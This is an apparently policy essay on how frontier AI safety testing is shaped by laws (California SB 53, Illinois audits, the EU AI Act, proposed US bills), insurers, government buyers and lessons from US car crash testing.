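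Some secrecy is sensible for a hacking test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts classification but objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, with nobody to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE act as assessors, because they already have secure premises and don't depend on developers' money. This seems a clear improvement, though it would take some extra time, and it would reveal nothing to the public.

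### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

The law makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but each developer still decides what to promise in its framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability, and the group argued that this rating meant the company's framework required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could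 also work independently for long periods. The company had acknowledged that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. Without a good test, a regulator would struggle to show that OpenAI had violated its framework.

California and New York have passed similar laws, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois became the first state to require them when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law applies from January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the interval as time to build the auditing expertise the law will need.

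Some of that wait was political. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits from 2026. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditors will check only whether a company complies with its own standards. A company that weakens its standards, as several did in 2025 and 2026, will pass the audit more easily.

The EU has the strictest rules in force. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and most leading Western developers have signed it, though Meta has not. The code generally expects signatories to use independent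 outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

### When the law waited for standards

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, are the clearest case of missing tools delaying a law. The rules were due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026. Companies would normally show that they comply by following technical standards, and in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and a draft of one of the main standards, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025.

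The next month the Commission proposed a postponement, saying that the standards were late and that some countries had been slow to appoint authorities. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and until August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery.

The missing standards were a real obstacle for companies, but they were not the only reason. In July 2025, dozens of European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation generally.

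The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time, even though those models had no finished standards either. Independent experts wrote the code of practice in under a year, and the Commission published it three weeks before the duties began. Their job was easier because the code applies to a few large developers, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in many industries. Still, this example suggests that lawmakers can start with a provisional guide when only a few well-funded companies have to follow it.

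### Should evaluators need a licence?

In the US Congress, the main dispute about testing is over who may do it. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would license outside evaluators. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend a model, even one that its developer uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

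On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating. It also requires outside evaluation, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

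Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Financial auditing has the same problem, but accountants can lose their licences for bad work.

The draft also makes it hard to act on a bad result. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Zvi notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the breach of Hugging Face would not have met that threshold. Few evaluations today could show a court that harm on this scale was imminent, so a strict burden of proof favours release when the tests are weak.

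Anthropic had some reason to fear a government with broader powers. The US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock, whom Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considered Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought limiting the executive's powers could make sense for people who don't trust it. He also preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement that they work continuously with a developer.

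At first, those rules may help measurement more than a licence would. METR learned far more from 11 weeks inside Anthropic than it could have from a certificate, and there is no agreed standard yet that a licence could be used to enforce. The draft bill's more serious fault is that it would not let Commerce add a standard later but would stop states from applying their own rules on outside evaluation.

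Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the wording on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators. He also promised proposals on evaluators' qualifications and said the company was considering how to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. By December the FRONTIER Act was changing too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the bill's Democratic author was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI that helps build new AI. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

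### Insurers

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to find out how likely they are. Suppose that a developer faces a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, and that a $3 million test would reveal a fault and so reduce the chance to 1%. The test saves

(0.02 − 0.01) × $1 billion = $10 million

on average, so an uninsured developer would run it. With full insurance at a fixed price, the developer would gain nothing from the test and would skip it. Economists call this weakening of the incentive to be careful *moral hazard*. If the insurer takes $10 million off the premium for developers that run the test, the incentive returns.

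Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes written safety codes, inspected their clients and paid for safety research. In other cases they have underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout thinks insurance can add the most for catastrophes that hurt people other than the policyholder, because the market does the least to prevent those.

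Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law, and proposes making a few major developers buy catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer would not have to compete by asking fewer questions, and joint owners would have a reason to check on one another. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, but the company did not fund the research.

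So far, many insurers have moved to limit their cover for AI losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with one AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

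An insurer can exclude AI failures from a policy without testing any AI system, though the exclusion may prompt a business to ask how reliable its own system is, since it would have to pay for the failures itself.

A few insurers do require tests. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered poor performance by AI systems since 2018 and examines each system before insuring it. Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for chatbot errors in 2025. It assesses how well a model performs at the start and can pay out if performance later drops. Trout's employer sells policies tied to its own standard for AI agents, which includes regular technical tests.

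These products mostly cover businesses that use AI, and faults that occur often enough for insurers to count them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. To price cover for a catastrophe, an insurer would also need to know whether the chance of one is 2% or 0.02%, and it has no past claims to work from. Insurance could therefore encourage testing for common failures soon, but it would do less to encourage testing for rare ones until better estimates exist.

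### What do customers ask for?

Some buyers ask about safety, but mostly about the supplier's procedures. Anthropic obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, in January 2025, and other large suppliers have done the same. These certificates help suppliers sell to big organisations. They show that an auditor has checked how the company manages AI, but they don't show how often a model gives a harmful answer.

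Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers, because these are likely to affect future contracts. This is a law firm's advice, so it is weak evidence of what buyers already do.

The best example of a customer changing what developers measure involves political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral. OpenAI published a new test of political bias that October, and Anthropic released its own test for anyone to use in November. Both companies had worked on the subject before, so the order was probably only part of the reason. Still, two leading developers published measurements within four months of a very large customer saying what it wanted. Most tests of catastrophic risk are much harder to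 build, but the government could already ask for scores on many existing safety benchmarks.

Government buyers have not pushed consistently for safety. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments use them. The executive order issued a month later contained no such rule. Tom's Hardware reports that in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer might conclude from that dispute that its biggest customer wanted fewer safeguards.

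### How long did car safety take?

Car safety in the United States went through a similar sequence of alarm, law and measurement. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of neglecting safety. Ten months later, in September 1966, the president signed a law that let the government set safety standards. In 1979 the government began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results. It replaced the technical scores with star ratings in 1993, and carmakers came to feature the stars in their advertisements.

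Drivers therefore waited more than 13 years after the book for comparable crash results, and 28 years for an easy-to-understand rating. On the same timetable, AI would get its first comparable ratings in early 2037. Measurement of AI risk has been fast by this standard, but legislation has been slow, and Congress had still not passed a general law on AI safety more than three years after concern jumped.

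The law also helped before the ratings existed. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to 3.3 in 1979, as cars gained seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Better roads and a lower speed limit explain part of the drop, but regulators evidently didn't need a detailed comparison of cars to require seat belts.

Insurers eventually improved the measurement of car safety, but their tests also saturated as carmakers designed for them. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, began rating cars in a crash that hit only part of the front. Carmakers redesigned their cars until most models earned the top rating, and in 2012 the institute added a harder test in which an even smaller part of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Some makers then strengthened mainly that side. In 2016 the institute tested the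 passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well.

Car crash tests go out of date much more slowly than AI tests. A car design stays much the same for years, and people's bones don't change. The 35-mile-an-hour crash test is still in use after more than 45 years, with new dummies and scoring, whereas METR's enlarged set of software tasks lasted 99 days.

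Cars are also easier to test in other ways. The government can buy one from a dealer and crash it without asking the maker, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. About 50,000 Americans died on the roads each year in the late 1960s, so researchers could check whether cars that did well in tests also protected people in real crashes. Nobody can check a test for biological weapons this way without real attacks to compare it with.

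### Can a rule fix a bad test in place?

Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and car safety provides an example. The federal rule that brought airbags into American cars required tests with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and an airbag had to inflate with great force to pass. Airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, most of them children. Regulators changed the test in 1997, and nearly 90% of the deaths were in cars made before the 1998 models.

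But airbags saved tens of thousands of lives, many of them under the old test, so waiting for a perfect dummy would have caused far more deaths than it prevented. The mistake was to keep the test for years after evidence against it began to appear. Regulators had that evidence because they investigated individual deaths, which is an argument for making AI developers report incidents.

Some AI rules use the amount of computing power spent on training a model as a stand-in for how dangerous it is, and their threshold may be going out of date. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California used the same figure in 2025, and so does the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing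 power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring a result and leaving the choice of test open. The EU's AI Act, for instance, calls for evaluations that reflect the state of the art. But this leaves more room for argument, as OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. A named test is easier to enforce, but AI tests go out of date so fast that a law naming one would need to let a regulator replace it within months. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department strong powers to write and revise rules. It is unclear whether the department could keep up, since the government's own testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head.
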